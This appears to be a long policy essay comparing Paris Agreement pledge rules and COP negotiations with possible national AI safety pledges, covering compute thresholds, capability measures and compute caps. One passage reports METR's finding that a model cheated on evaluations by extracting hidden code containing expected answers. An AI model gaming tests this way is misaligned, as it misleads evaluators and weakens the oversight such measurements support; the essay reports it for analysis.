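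Net-zero goals probably matter more. A government that has promised net zero by 2060 has accepted an absolute limit for that year, and can find one for 2035 by drawing a line to net zero, as the EU and Japan did. The UNFCCC reports that most of the 64 new pledges are linked to long-term goals, and that together the pledges lie roughly on a straight line to net zero. A target set as a percentage below a forecast must be converted to an absolute level before it fits on such a line. A distant goal puts less pressure on the form of the next pledge, though, and India, which aims for net zero in 2070, has kept its intensity target.

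Carbon markets may give governments another reason to adopt absolute economy-wide targets, since adjusting for a trade is simplest when the pledge is in tonnes. Among the same 64 Parties, the share interested in the Agreement's voluntary cooperation rose from 64 to 89 per cent, or by about 16 countries. Only about five more countries adopted economy-wide targets, so most of those newly interested in cooperation did not widen their coverage. A country that hopes to sell emission cuts also has a reason to avoid a strict limit, because for every tonne it sells, it must add a tonne to its own emissions total.

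Donors may have helped by paying for inventories and modelling, and they have an interest in targets they can check. But there is little evidence for this, and donor support can't explain why richer countries such as South Korea switched.

Pressure from other governments seems weaker than the designers of the Agreement hoped. For example, Türkiye kept a baseline target for 2035 even though it was competing with Australia to host the 2026 climate conference when it announced the target, and could expect unusual scrutiny. Mondaq's *Türkiye's NDC 3.0 Document On The Road To COP31* summarises the criticism that followed, which was that the target lacked an absolute reduction and a date for peak emissions. Türkiye did state its limit in tonnes, which gives analysts most of what an absolute target would.

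Navroz Dubash, a climate policy scholar at Princeton, offers a more convincing account in Down To Earth's *The NDC death loop (Part 2)*. He argues that a pledge works better as a focus for national politics than as a tool for naming and shaming. On this view, a government changes the form of its target when the new form suits its own plans. China's move to an absolute target for 2035 fits this account, because the country was already introducing domestic limits on total emissions.

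### Why India and others keep other targets

Many poorer countries still expect their emissions to grow. If developing economies' energy emissions grew at the rate the IEA derives from their pledges, they would be about a third higher in 2035 than in 2024. These countries could set absolute targets, since Article 4.4 allows targets that limit emissions without reducing them, but they would have to present them as permitted increases. India can now announce a 47 per cent cut in emissions intensity. If it stated the same target in tonnes, it would have to announce a rise of about 64 per cent from 2023, based on Climate Action Tracker's conversion.

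India also objects on principle, arguing that stressing whether pledges can be quantified undermines each country's right to determine its own, Down To Earth reported. It wants rich countries to lead and to provide the finance and technology that poorer ones need. If India accepted an absolute target, it would give up part of the distinction that Article 4.4 draws between rich and poorer countries, and other governments might then press it for a stricter target.

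Sunita Narain, who heads the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi, gives a further reason for caution. She points out that rich countries have missed earlier targets, and that poorer countries have not always received the finance on which they made their pledges conditional. A government that accepts a strict limit expecting financial support bears the risk that the money never arrives.

These are good reasons for a growing country to refuse a low limit, but weaker reasons to refuse even an estimate in tonnes. India's stronger worry is probably that an estimate would set a precedent, which is harder to answer because several governments do want such figures to become targets.

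### The dispute over "features"

Since 2015, the Parties have had a mandate to consider further guidance on the "features" of NDCs, but they have never agreed what a feature is. In the UNFCCC's *Compilation of in-session submissions* (2024), Chile describes features as the common characteristics that Parties should observe when preparing their pledges, such as the five-year cycle. Other governments use the word for requirements they would like to add, such as a figure in tonnes in every pledge.

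At Katowice in 2018, the Parties only noted that the Agreement outlines the features of NDCs, and postponed further discussion until 2024. When they resumed the discussion in Baku that November, fourteen countries and groups submitted written views.

Australia wanted pledges to be quantified in CO2 equivalent, at least partly unconditional and in line with net-zero targets. It also wanted them to include a date for peak emissions, and wanted Parties to "strive" for absolute targets. Colombia asked for economy-wide targets in CO2 equivalent. It wanted governments to consider their total emissions over the pledge period as well as those in the final year, which would bring pledges closer to Kyoto's multi-year budgets.

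The African Group replied that this amounted to "effectively rewriting" Article 4.4. It said that if others insisted on new features, these must also cover adaptation, finance, and loss and damage (the harm that countries can't adapt to). Developed countries would also have to state in their NDCs how much finance they would provide, a demand that the Parties had dropped at Katowice. The group preferred to close the subject until 2030.

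The Arab Group, represented by Saudi Arabia, wanted the talks on features to deal with adaptation, finance and technology. It argued that they should leave aside the matters covered by the Katowice information rules, which mostly concern emissions, because the Parties will review those rules from 2027. The talks would then have left out emissions, the part of a pledge that other countries most want to compare.

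Chile also wanted to close the item, but for a different reason. It shared the concern that pledges were too weak, but thought new features would not help because ambition depends on what governments decide to do. The experience of Brazil and South Korea partly supports this view, since a country can change its type of target and either lower its emissions limit substantially or keep it the same. The case for comparability still stands, though, because even a weak pledge is more useful to others if they can understand it.

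The EU asked for a report from the secretariat, yearly workshops and a continuing place on the agenda. By the evening of 19 November, the negotiators' draft dealt only with timing. UNFCCC's *Further guidance on features of nationally determined contributions* (2024) offers three options, with the Parties finishing the work in 2026, 2027 or 2028. *Summary of the 2024 Baku Climate Change Conference* (Bansard, Eni-ibukun and colleagues, 2024) lists the features of nationally determined contributions among the subjects on which the conference reached no agreement. The item returned to the agenda two years later in Antalya.

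Both sides there repeated much of what they had said in Baku. The main account of the talks is *Parties clash over 'features' of nationally determined contributions* (Chatterjee, 2026), an update from Third World Network, an advocacy group generally sympathetic to developing countries' positions. The EU, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway, Canada and New Zealand wanted future pledges to be quantifiable and comparable, as did the small island states and the least developed countries. They argued that the world had passed 1.5 °C of warming and that governments needed to be able to assess the cuts that would bring temperatures back down.

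China, speaking for the Like-Minded Developing Countries, answered that the Agreement already gives enough guidance and that the task was only to compile existing features. India, Egypt, the African Group and the Arab Group also defended each country's right to write its own pledge. Egypt added that nobody had defined what a pledge aligned with 1.5 °C would be. This objection is reasonable, because researchers get very different national limits from the same temperature goal depending on which principle of fairness they use. But it doesn't apply to a request for figures in tonnes, which needs no agreement on fairness.

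Poor countries were therefore on both sides of the dispute. Most of the least developed countries are in Africa, so many governments belonged both to a group that wanted new features and to one that opposed them. Small islands and very poor countries emit little but suffer much from warming, so they have a strong interest in being able to compare large emitters' pledges.

After four rounds of consultations, the officials leading the talks proposed to continue in 2027. Several developing countries refused because they wanted to end the discussion in Antalya, while developed countries wanted to resume it in June. The Parties reached no consensus. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) explain in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* that, under the conference's draft rules of procedure, an unfinished item automatically goes on the next session's agenda. The subject therefore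 stayed open, but those who wanted new guidance got none.

The conference was a poor setting for compromise. Its main political declaration also failed, and accounts differ on why. Chatterjee and Kung mainly blame the EU for insisting on a reference to moving away from fossil fuels. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the United Kingdom and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected a text without clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance, and that many developing countries criticised the lack of progress on finance.

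The failure on features has probably done little harm so far. By 19 November 2026, 167 Parties had filed their new pledges, according to Yeni Şafak's *COP31 presidency unveils 2nd draft focused on Paris goals, electrification*, so new guidance would have come too late for most Parties. Governments would need a decision by about 2028 to have time to use it in the next round, which is due around the start of 2030.

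They may have a better chance in the coming review of the information rules. The African Group would struggle to argue that asking countries for their expected emissions in tonnes rewrites Article 4.4, though India might still object to the emphasis on numbers.

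## Applying the unit-free rules to national AI safety pledges

AI safety has no common unit like the tonne of emissions, so a government cannot be asked for an expected total in the target year. Much of the Katowice form works without one, though. A government can state a starting point, a period and a list of exclusions whether it has promised to cut emissions or to test AI models.

### What governments have promised so far

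Governments have mostly made their AI safety promises in joint statements rather than national pledges. About 60 countries signed the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Olson's *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe* called the statement vague.

In September 2026 Finland's president and Norway's prime minister called for mandatory testing of frontier models (the most capable AI systems) before release. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 leaders, none from the United States or China, endorsed the call, and that the call sets no technical thresholds. Later that week, the American and Chinese presidents agreed only to continue a dialogue on AI and to discuss a way to notify each other of incidents, according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields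 AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026).

That November, nine governments and nine companies made more detailed pledges in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), which is unrelated to the Paris Agreement. They promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standardized format. They give no dates or starting values. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed when BetaKit published *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, considers the declaration too weak.

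Talks on military AI have produced even less. On 21 November 2026, governments extended talks on a possible autonomous weapons accord by two years without committing to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

The Council of Europe opened a binding AI convention for signature in 2024. According to GPPi, a Berlin think tank, it obliges the states that ratify it to respect human rights and take democratic values into account. But no treaty requires each government to file its own AI safety pledge, or collects such pledges in one place.

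### Who wants a Paris Agreement for AI

Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, proposes an AI agreement based partly on the Paris climate treaty in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, published in Pearls and Irritations. It would copy the treaty's voluntary commitments, regular updates, reliable measurement, mutual pressure and broad participation. It would add testing and verification from nuclear arms control, because governments trust each other less on AI than on climate. It would also define frontier models and make incident reporting mandatory.

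*Towards A Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons From The Paris Agreement* (2026) recommends a similar mix of voluntary commitments, peer accountability and shared goals. It proposes phasing in the AI agreement, giving developing countries technical help and having separate layers for different domains of AI.

Most of the objections are to the Paris Agreement itself. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, points out that governments needed 21 yearly conferences to reach a treaty whose core emission cuts are not binding, and wants them to start negotiating enforceable AI rules now. *What AI governance can learn from climate* objects that countries could leave the Agreement without penalty. It prefers the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on gases that destroy the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

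Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* repeats the objection that self-set targets let countries promise little, and adds that most experts who compare the two fields would rather copy the IPCC than a climate treaty. The UN now has a scientific panel on AI, which published its first thematic brief in September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Such a panel has a harder job than the IPCC. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, report criticisms that the IPCC could build on almost two decades of international assessments and that researchers on digital technology often can't get the data they need. Norway's prime minister looks to the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model instead, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee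 AI development* (2026).

Perlo's most serious objection is that only a few countries, above all the United States and China, control frontier AI, while almost every country emits greenhouse gases. An AI agreement with 190 members but without those two would leave out most frontier AI.

That is a strong argument against relying on voluntary pledges, but it does little to weaken the case for the rules for writing them, because a binding promise to test frontier models would also need a start date and a definition of "frontier". So the rules are worth testing whichever kind of agreement governments choose.

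### Seven rules, applied to AI

A pledge first has to say that somebody will do something. In the accord they signed at the White House in September 2026, six American companies state that they "believe each company should implement" certain controls and audits. A former government negotiator complains in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that "believe" and "should" are unfalsifiable. The companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly, and even that can't be checked until they say how often.

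**Reference point and data source.** Under Annex I, a country gives the indicator's value in a starting year and the source of the figure. A government that has promised to publish evaluation results would state how many evaluations its institute carried out in 2026 and how many it published. These figures are probably in the institute's own files. Figures for pledges about companies are harder to find, because the government needs a register of the models they train and the tests they run, and may not have one. A statistician can reconstruct old emissions from fuel sales, but perhaps nobody recorded which tests a company ran in 2025. The government could start from the pledge's first year instead. It would then gain from counting few tests that year, because later increases would look larger, much as China could gain from a higher emissions peak.

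**Conditions for revision.** Many proposals for AI rules apply only to models above a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) explains that these thresholds have to change because better algorithms need less compute to produce the same model. A government would therefore have to say in advance who may change the threshold, on what evidence and with how much notice.

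Otherwise the government could loosen the pledge as quietly as Mexico did when it raised its forecast. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the number of covered models from 12 to 4. The government could test only those 4 and still report that it tests every covered model. Publishing a year of results at both thresholds would expose this. The rule is weakest when something unforeseen happens, such as a new training method that makes the threshold meaningless. The government would then have a good reason to depart from its own conditions, but other governments would struggle to tell whether it was an excuse.

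**Start and end dates** are very easy to supply, but deciding what has to happen by them is harder. A company may give selected customers a model weeks before the public gets it, and its own staff may have used it for months before that. A company that promises to test "before release" should specify which of these counts as release.

Under the Paris rule on coverage, a government would list the developers, models and risks its AI pledge covers, and explain what it leaves out. Secrecy is the main threat to this rule. Harvard International Review notes that critics fault the Council of Europe's AI convention for its exceptions for private and military activities. A government could satisfy the rule by writing "national security" beside such an exception. When a climate pledge leaves out methane, the national inventory still shows roughly how much methane the country emits. Without an inventory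 of AI models, readers can't tell whether the exempt military models are one in fifty or half. Publishing the number of exempt models would help, though in a country with only two or three, the number might itself be secret.

The rule against dropping anything once included needs the most adaptation. Methane will still be a greenhouse gas in 2035, but a test of hacking skill may be useless within a year because every new model passes it. Requiring institutes to keep every test would waste their time on obsolete ones, but requiring them to keep only broad categories, such as "cyber risks", would let a government replace a hard test with an easy one. A workable version might let an institute retire a test only after running it and its replacement on the same models.

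**Self-chosen indicators in a standard table.** The table would carry over almost unchanged, since it only requires each government to use the same indicator in every report. But the indicator may not mean much. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes to a test's wording can significantly change a model's results, and that the UK's AI Security Institute says evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. Governments will therefore be tempted to report what they can count, such as the number of tests completed, and leave out what the tests found. Under the Paris Agreement, readers can compare a flattering indicator with the country's total emissions, but no AI figure could serve the same purpose.

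**Expert review.** Climate reviewers work mainly from reports and inventories. AI reviewers would need unpublished test results and company records. Some of these should stay secret, because a detailed account of how a model helps someone build a weapon is itself dangerous. A small team with security clearance could read the records and publish only whether the government's figures match them.

The Paris ban on judging whether a pledge is adequate would be more harmful for AI safety pledges than it is for climate pledges. Reviewers could confirm that an institute had tested a model, but might not be allowed to say the test was too short to find anything. They would also have to judge each country by its own methods, at least at first. Japan's prime minister stressed after the November meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International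 security of the AI* (2026).

### Two invented pledges

Suppose Country A pledges to test every AI model above a compute threshold before release, and Country B pledges to raise its AI safety institute's budget by half. An adapted Katowice form might look like this.

| Item | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 4 of 10 models tested (40%) in 2027 | $40 million in 2027 |
| Target | 100% of models released in 2030 | $60 million in 2030, in 2027 prices |
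| Data source | National register of models, institute's test records | Institute's audited accounts |
| Period | 1 January 2028 to 31 December 2030 | 1 January 2028 to 31 December 2030 |
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks | Staff, computing and research grants |
| Exclusions | Military models, because of secrecy; the government publishes their number | A new office building, because it is a one-off cost |
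| Conditions for revision | New threshold only in January, after six months' notice, with a year of results at both levels | If the institute gains or loses a task, the government also recalculates the 2027 figure |
| Indicator | Share of models that the institute tested before release | Yearly spending in 2027 prices |

Small entries on the form can matter a lot. If Country B had left out "in 2027 prices" and inflation ran at 3 per cent a year, $60 million in 2030 would buy only what $54.9 million bought in 2027, so the real increase would be 37 per cent instead of 50 per cent.

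Two years later, both governments fill in the progress table, with the two percentages that would show whether they are on schedule.

| Entry for 2029 | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 40% | $40 million |
| Latest value | 75% (9 of 12 models) | $52 million |
| Target | 100% | $60 million |
| Share of the required change achieved | 58% | 60% |
| Share of the period that has passed | 67% | 67% |

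Both countries are slightly behind, and outsiders can confirm it. Auditors can check Country B's spending. Reviewers can compare Country A's register with the models companies have announced and ask about any that are missing.

Country B's score of 60 per cent against 58 does not justify ranking it first, because the percentages depend on what each government chose to promise. If Country B had pledged to double its budget to $80 million, its increase to $52 million would be only 30 per cent of the required change.

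Ranking the two countries properly would require an estimate of how much each had reduced the risk from AI. Country B's extra $12 million could pay for 24 tests at $500,000 each, 6 at $2 million each, or none if the institute spent it on basic research. Even if an analyst knew the number of tests, nobody knows how much harm one test prevents. An analyst can convert electric cars into tonnes of CO2 with a few standard factors and a disputed forecast, but there are no standard factors for converting these two pledges into reduced risk.

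A good score also doesn't mean that a country has become safer. If Country A's companies had trained the three untested models just below the threshold, its score would have been 9 out of 9. Its government also promised only to test models, so it could reach 100 per cent even if companies released every model that did badly. Country B could meet its target by paying the same staff more, although higher pay might stop them leaving for the companies they test. The form makes these gaps easier to find, since a reader can see that Country A doesn't state what happens after a bad result.

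### How long should an AI pledge last?

A five-year AI pledge made in late 2021 would have run until late 2026, despite predating both ChatGPT and the first national AI safety institute. The climate calendar leaves even longer, about ten years, between filing a pledge and its target date. Slaughter (2015) praised the Paris Agreement partly because permanent, binding commitments can't keep up with a fast-moving problem, but she was writing about the climate, which changes far more slowly than AI.

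Scholefield and colleagues review proposals for much more frequent revisions. One has governments meet at least once a year to reconsider a compute threshold, and another recommends revising it as often as every couple of months. Governments could present updates at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an existing yearly UN forum described in the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026).

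Shorter cycles take more staff time. If two officials need three months to prepare a pledge, each pledge takes half a person-year. For an institute with ten specialists, a yearly cycle would take 5 per cent of their time, compared with 1 per cent for a five-year cycle. Reviewers would also struggle to keep up, since climate reviewers already have trouble with reports that are due every two years. An AI agreement could review the few countries with frontier developers every year and the rest less often.

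The results would also be harder to interpret. With about ten models a year, one untested model lowers Country A's score by ten percentage points, so one bad year shows little. And if every new pledge has to go further than the last, a government that renews its pledge each year has a reason to promise very small steps.

Different parts of a pledge also need revising at different intervals. Country B's budget target could last three to five years, because an institute can't sensibly hire and dismiss specialists every few months. Country A's threshold probably needs a review every year. Diplomats working by consensus are poorly suited to yearly reviews. The autonomous weapons talks, for example, are now in their fourteenth year, by the count of Max Tegmark, an MIT researcher who campaigns for AI safety. A technical body would be quicker, and the EU's AI law already delegates revisions of its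 compute threshold to the EU AI Office, as Scholefield and colleagues note.

Governments could instead revise their pledges in response to events. The Finnish and Norwegian call suggests an institution that would convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". This would avoid needless paperwork in quiet years, but somebody would have to define the threshold and announce that a model had crossed it. The company that built the model will usually know first, and it may avoid testing for the threshold if an announcement would bring new rules. *What AI governance can learn from climate* also favours capability thresholds, but concedes that setting them has been difficult because the systems develop so fast. If a threshold were set too low, governments would meet unnecessarily, and they might stop attending after a few false alarms.

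An AI agreement could copy the Paris rule that lets governments strengthen a pledge at any time. It could also let them weaken a pledge only at fixed dates, after public notice. These rules would work for changes to a single number, because lowering Country A's threshold clearly brings in more models and raising Country B's target clearly means more money. But if Country A replaced its biological tests with more thorough cyber tests, nobody could tell from the form whether its pledge had become stronger or weaker.

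## Finding a substitute for the tonne in AI safety pledges

A government can replace a methane target with a CO2 target and show in tonnes whether its climate pledge has become stronger. It could not make the same comparison if it switched from biological to cyber tests of AI models, because no unit covers both. Several other practices under the Paris Agreement also rely on the tonne.

### What stops working

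Nobody can convert Country A's testing pledge into Country B's budget pledge, or either one into an amount of risk. The pledges therefore can't be added up into a world total, and it is only possible to count how many governments are on schedule.

Measuring how far pledges fall short of a goal requires a goal in the same unit as the pledges. Climate negotiators have a temperature limit and a carbon budget that follows from it. For AI, even people who propose strict limits struggle to define "safe enough". In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) compares conditions under which governments might relax such limits and finds that those closest to the real level of risk are generally the hardest to verify. An expiry date, for example, is easy to verify but doesn't indicate the level of risk.

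Trading fails for a different reason. A tonne of CO2 avoided in one country makes up for a tonne emitted in another, but safety tests don't offset each other in this way. Suppose Country A leaves three models untested and pays another country to test three extra ones. The two governments could record the deal with corresponding adjustments and their books would balance, but people would still be using the three untested models.

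Economists can calculate the cost of the last tonne a climate pledge avoids, but no one can calculate the cost of a unit of safety. If Country A spends $30 million on tests and Country B spends $20 million on staff, outsiders can compare the spending but not how much safety it bought.

### Counting training compute

The most obvious substitute is training compute, because lawmakers already use it. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. Its developer then has extra safety duties.

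Officials can estimate compute fairly well. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers, so an inspector could estimate compute from the number of chips and their running time, much as statisticians estimate emissions from fuel sales. The method leaves open which computing to count. A recital of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as well as the main training run. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether to include the computing a model uses after release. Governments could settle this in a common rulebook.

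A rulebook could not stop the unit from changing in value, because developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability as algorithms improve. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, assume that the number falls to a third each year, a rate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give a central estimate that it falls by a factor of about 6 each year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. A second calculation, which follows the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, gives a factor of about 9.

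The table applies these rates to a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today.

| Yearly improvement | Operations needed after five years |
|---|---|
| None | 10²⁵ |
| 3 times | 4 × 10²² |
| 6 times | 1.3 × 10²¹ |
| 9 times | 1.7 × 10²⁰ |
| 50 times | 3 × 10¹⁶ |

The last row is very unlikely. The highest estimates come from one family of models, Llama 3.1, and Ho and colleagues are suspicious of that family's results. But even the answers for the two central rates in the table, 3 and 6 times, differ by a factor of 32.

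Methane's warming potential has changed far less. The IPCC's 100-year value rose from 21 in 1995 to 28 in 2013, an increase of a third in 18 years. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they improve by a third in about three months. Analysts can restate an old methane figure exactly because they know both values, but to restate an old compute figure they have to choose a rate of algorithmic progress.

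This would make it impossible to enforce the rule that each pledge must go further than the last. Suppose a government promises that no company in its country will train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, and five years later lowers the limit to 10²². If algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, the new limit is stricter, because matching the most capable models allowed under the old one would take 4 × 10²² operations. If they became 6 times as efficient each year, the new limit is looser, even though the number is a thousand times smaller.

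The EU avoids part of this problem by using compute only as a first filter. The European Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities justify that. It must also amend the threshold when necessary to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in July 2026, two years after the law's adoption. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a model trained with about a tenth of that compute could by then have matched one trained at the threshold in 2024.

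Compute can be added up across countries, but the total is a poor measure of how dangerous the most capable model is. Ho and colleagues model capability as rising with the logarithm of the compute in a single training run, on a scale where GPT-5 is about one point above GPT-4. A run of 10²⁶ operations uses as much compute as a hundred runs of 10²⁴, but with the same algorithms, each of the smaller models would score about 0.8 points lower. If governments could trade compute allowances, a buyer could combine a hundred small ones into a single very large run. World compute would stay the same, but the most capable model could become considerably more dangerous.

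Compute is weakest as a substitute for the tonne in its link to harm. Scher and colleagues, who want a strict limit on compute, accept that nobody knows how much of it makes a model dangerous. Climate scientists can estimate how much warming another billion tonnes of CO2 will cause, but there is no such estimate of the harm from another 10²⁵ operations.

### Measuring capability instead

Governments could instead limit what models can do, which is closer to what worries governments. One well-known measure is the "50% time horizon" used by METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR then estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time.

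In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested on the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
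| Left out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Counted as success | Over 270 | Not given |

A government that had promised to block models with a time horizon above 100 hours could allow GPT-5.6 Sol under the first two rules but not the third. METR considers none of these figures robust, but it still concluded, mainly from other test scores and the long-term trend, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. Experts can therefore reach a judgment without a reliable number, but treaty reviewers could not check that judgment against a numerical limit.

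METR's usual rule also lowers the measured capability of a model that cheats. This is reasonable for a test of honest work, but under a capability limit, cheating would make a model look safer. The figures are not yet independent in the way national fuel statistics are. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

A score that combines many tests should be less sensitive to one disputed result. Ho and colleagues built such a score from 38 benchmarks and 179 models. They estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, which lets them compare models that never took the same test. The score predicts time horizons fairly well, but it can't replace the tonne because it has no natural zero. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of one old benchmark. On their scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and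 GPT-5 scores 2.65, or 66 per cent more. If they had set zero one point lower, the scores would be 2.60 and 3.65, and the difference only 40 per cent. A pledge to keep capability 20 per cent below some level would therefore mean different things on equally valid scales, and the sum of national scores would be meaningless.

One number also hides differences between kinds of skill. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the score predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Even a reliable score for a dangerous skill would not measure harm directly. Scholefield and colleagues note that a model that answers biology questions well may not be able to help a beginner build a weapon.

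### Is a sum the right total?

Adding up a common unit, the approach considered so far, is only one way to combine what countries do. Economists define a public good as something that benefits everyone and where one user's benefit leaves no less for others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI safety in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. They expect countries and companies to invest too little in safety because each can benefit from others' precautions without paying for them.

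Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguishes three ways in which individual efforts can produce a public good:

- Summation: the total is the sum of all efforts.
- Weakest link: the total equals the smallest effort.
- Best shot: the total equals the largest effort.

Barrett's *Why cooperate?* (2007) applies a similar division to international problems, and Anomaly's *Book Review* (2009) summarises his examples. Slowing climate change takes the combined effort of many countries, but Monaco's inaction would hardly affect the result. Eradicating polio takes effort from every country, because the virus can spread again from the last one that has it. One capable country is enough to deflect an asteroid.

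The choice of rule determines which improvements count. In this invented example, three AI developers have safety levels of 9, 9 and 2 on a ten-point scale.

| Situation | Summation | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 2 | 9 |
| One careful developer goes from 9 to 10 | 21 | 2 | 10 |
| The careless developer goes from 2 to 5 | 23 | 5 | 9 |

Safety research is partly a best-shot good, since every developer can copy a method that one of them publishes. Ordinary AI-assisted fraud is closer to summation, because each case adds to the losses. The weakest-link rule fits the risk that someone builds an uncontrollable system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome.

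Racing makes this more likely. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which firms compete to build a transformative AI first. Each firm can improve its chances by cutting safety, which pushes its rivals to do the same. The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, so unlike in a weakest-link model, a careless firm that loses does no harm. But carelessness helps a firm win, so the result is often similar.

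Summation still has a good argument in its favour, if one adds up risks instead of safety levels. Suppose nine developers each have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a tenth has a 5 per cent chance, and the chances are independent. The overall risk is then:

1 − (0.999⁹ × 0.95) = 5.9 per cent

That is almost exactly the sum of the ten risks. Halving the nine careful developers' risks would cut the total to 5.4 per cent, while halving the careless developer's risk would cut it to 3.4 per cent. So a sum would be the right total if anyone could measure these probabilities, and, like the weakest-link rule, it would direct attention to the careless developer. Counts of tests or dollars don't do this, because they give that developer no more weight than the others. Hirshleifer later described cases between summation and weakest link, in which lower contributions get more weight, and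 many AI risks are probably of this kind.

A weakest-link report would be easier to produce in one respect. To find the lowest value, reviewers only need a scale on which they can rank developers, so a capability or safety score without a natural zero might be good enough. But the report would have to include every developer that matters, because a reckless company left out of it may have the lowest value, which determines the result. Omissions matter less in an emissions inventory, where missing 1 per cent of the world's emissions makes the total only 1 per cent too low.

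The weakest-link rule also changes who has to take part. Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a pause by the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years before the next developer did. An AI agreement that leaves out the second-best developer may therefore only delay the danger, whereas a climate agreement still cuts emissions without the second-largest emitter.

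Economic theory gives a little more hope about voluntary pledges. Hirshleifer shows that people underprovide weakest-link goods less than goods that depend on total contributions, because nobody can leave the work to others. *All It Takes Is One* (2021) reports an experiment in which people contributed towards a threshold whose level was uncertain, which resembles not knowing how much safety is enough. The uncertainty made them much less likely to reach the threshold under the weakest-link rule. Non-binding pledges improved their chances whether the weakest contribution or the total counted, but helped more when it was the weakest.

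The experiment supports Paris-style promises among the few countries with frontier developers, but the evidence is limited because a participant who contributes little to a common fund only saves money, while a developer that skimps on safety may also win a market or a military advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that officials might accept even a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed worse.

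### Compute caps

Some researchers propose using compute as an absolute unit, even though its value changes. The treaties they propose would limit each training run separately, so nobody would have to add up national totals or convert other pledges into computing operations.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose one of the strictest versions. An agreement led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, would have exceeded the limit. Governments would also locate existing AI chips, track new ones and require any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to be kept in a monitored facility. Of all the measures in these proposals,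 tracking chips is the closest to an emissions inventory, because chips are a physical input that is hard to hide in large amounts.

The proposal also accounts for developers achieving more with the same compute over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take only 10²² after about four years, and developers could then reach it without any monitoring. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better algorithms too. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, and would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services.

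In effect, they would keep the unit stable by stopping the progress that changes it. Restricting research is a drastic way to preserve a measure, and they acknowledge that it is normally a bad idea. They defend it as necessary to prevent human extinction, so the case for it depends on how likely one thinks extinction is. The restriction may also fail. They cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of average progress. A similar discovery made in secret could suddenly make the cap much weaker.

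A compute cap without limits on research would slow AI progress but not stop it. Ho and colleagues find that the capability of leading models has risen by about 0.55 points a year. With compute held constant, better algorithms would add about 0.3 points a year, though the figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. Algorithms might improve more slowly under a cap, because researchers need large training runs to test their ideas.

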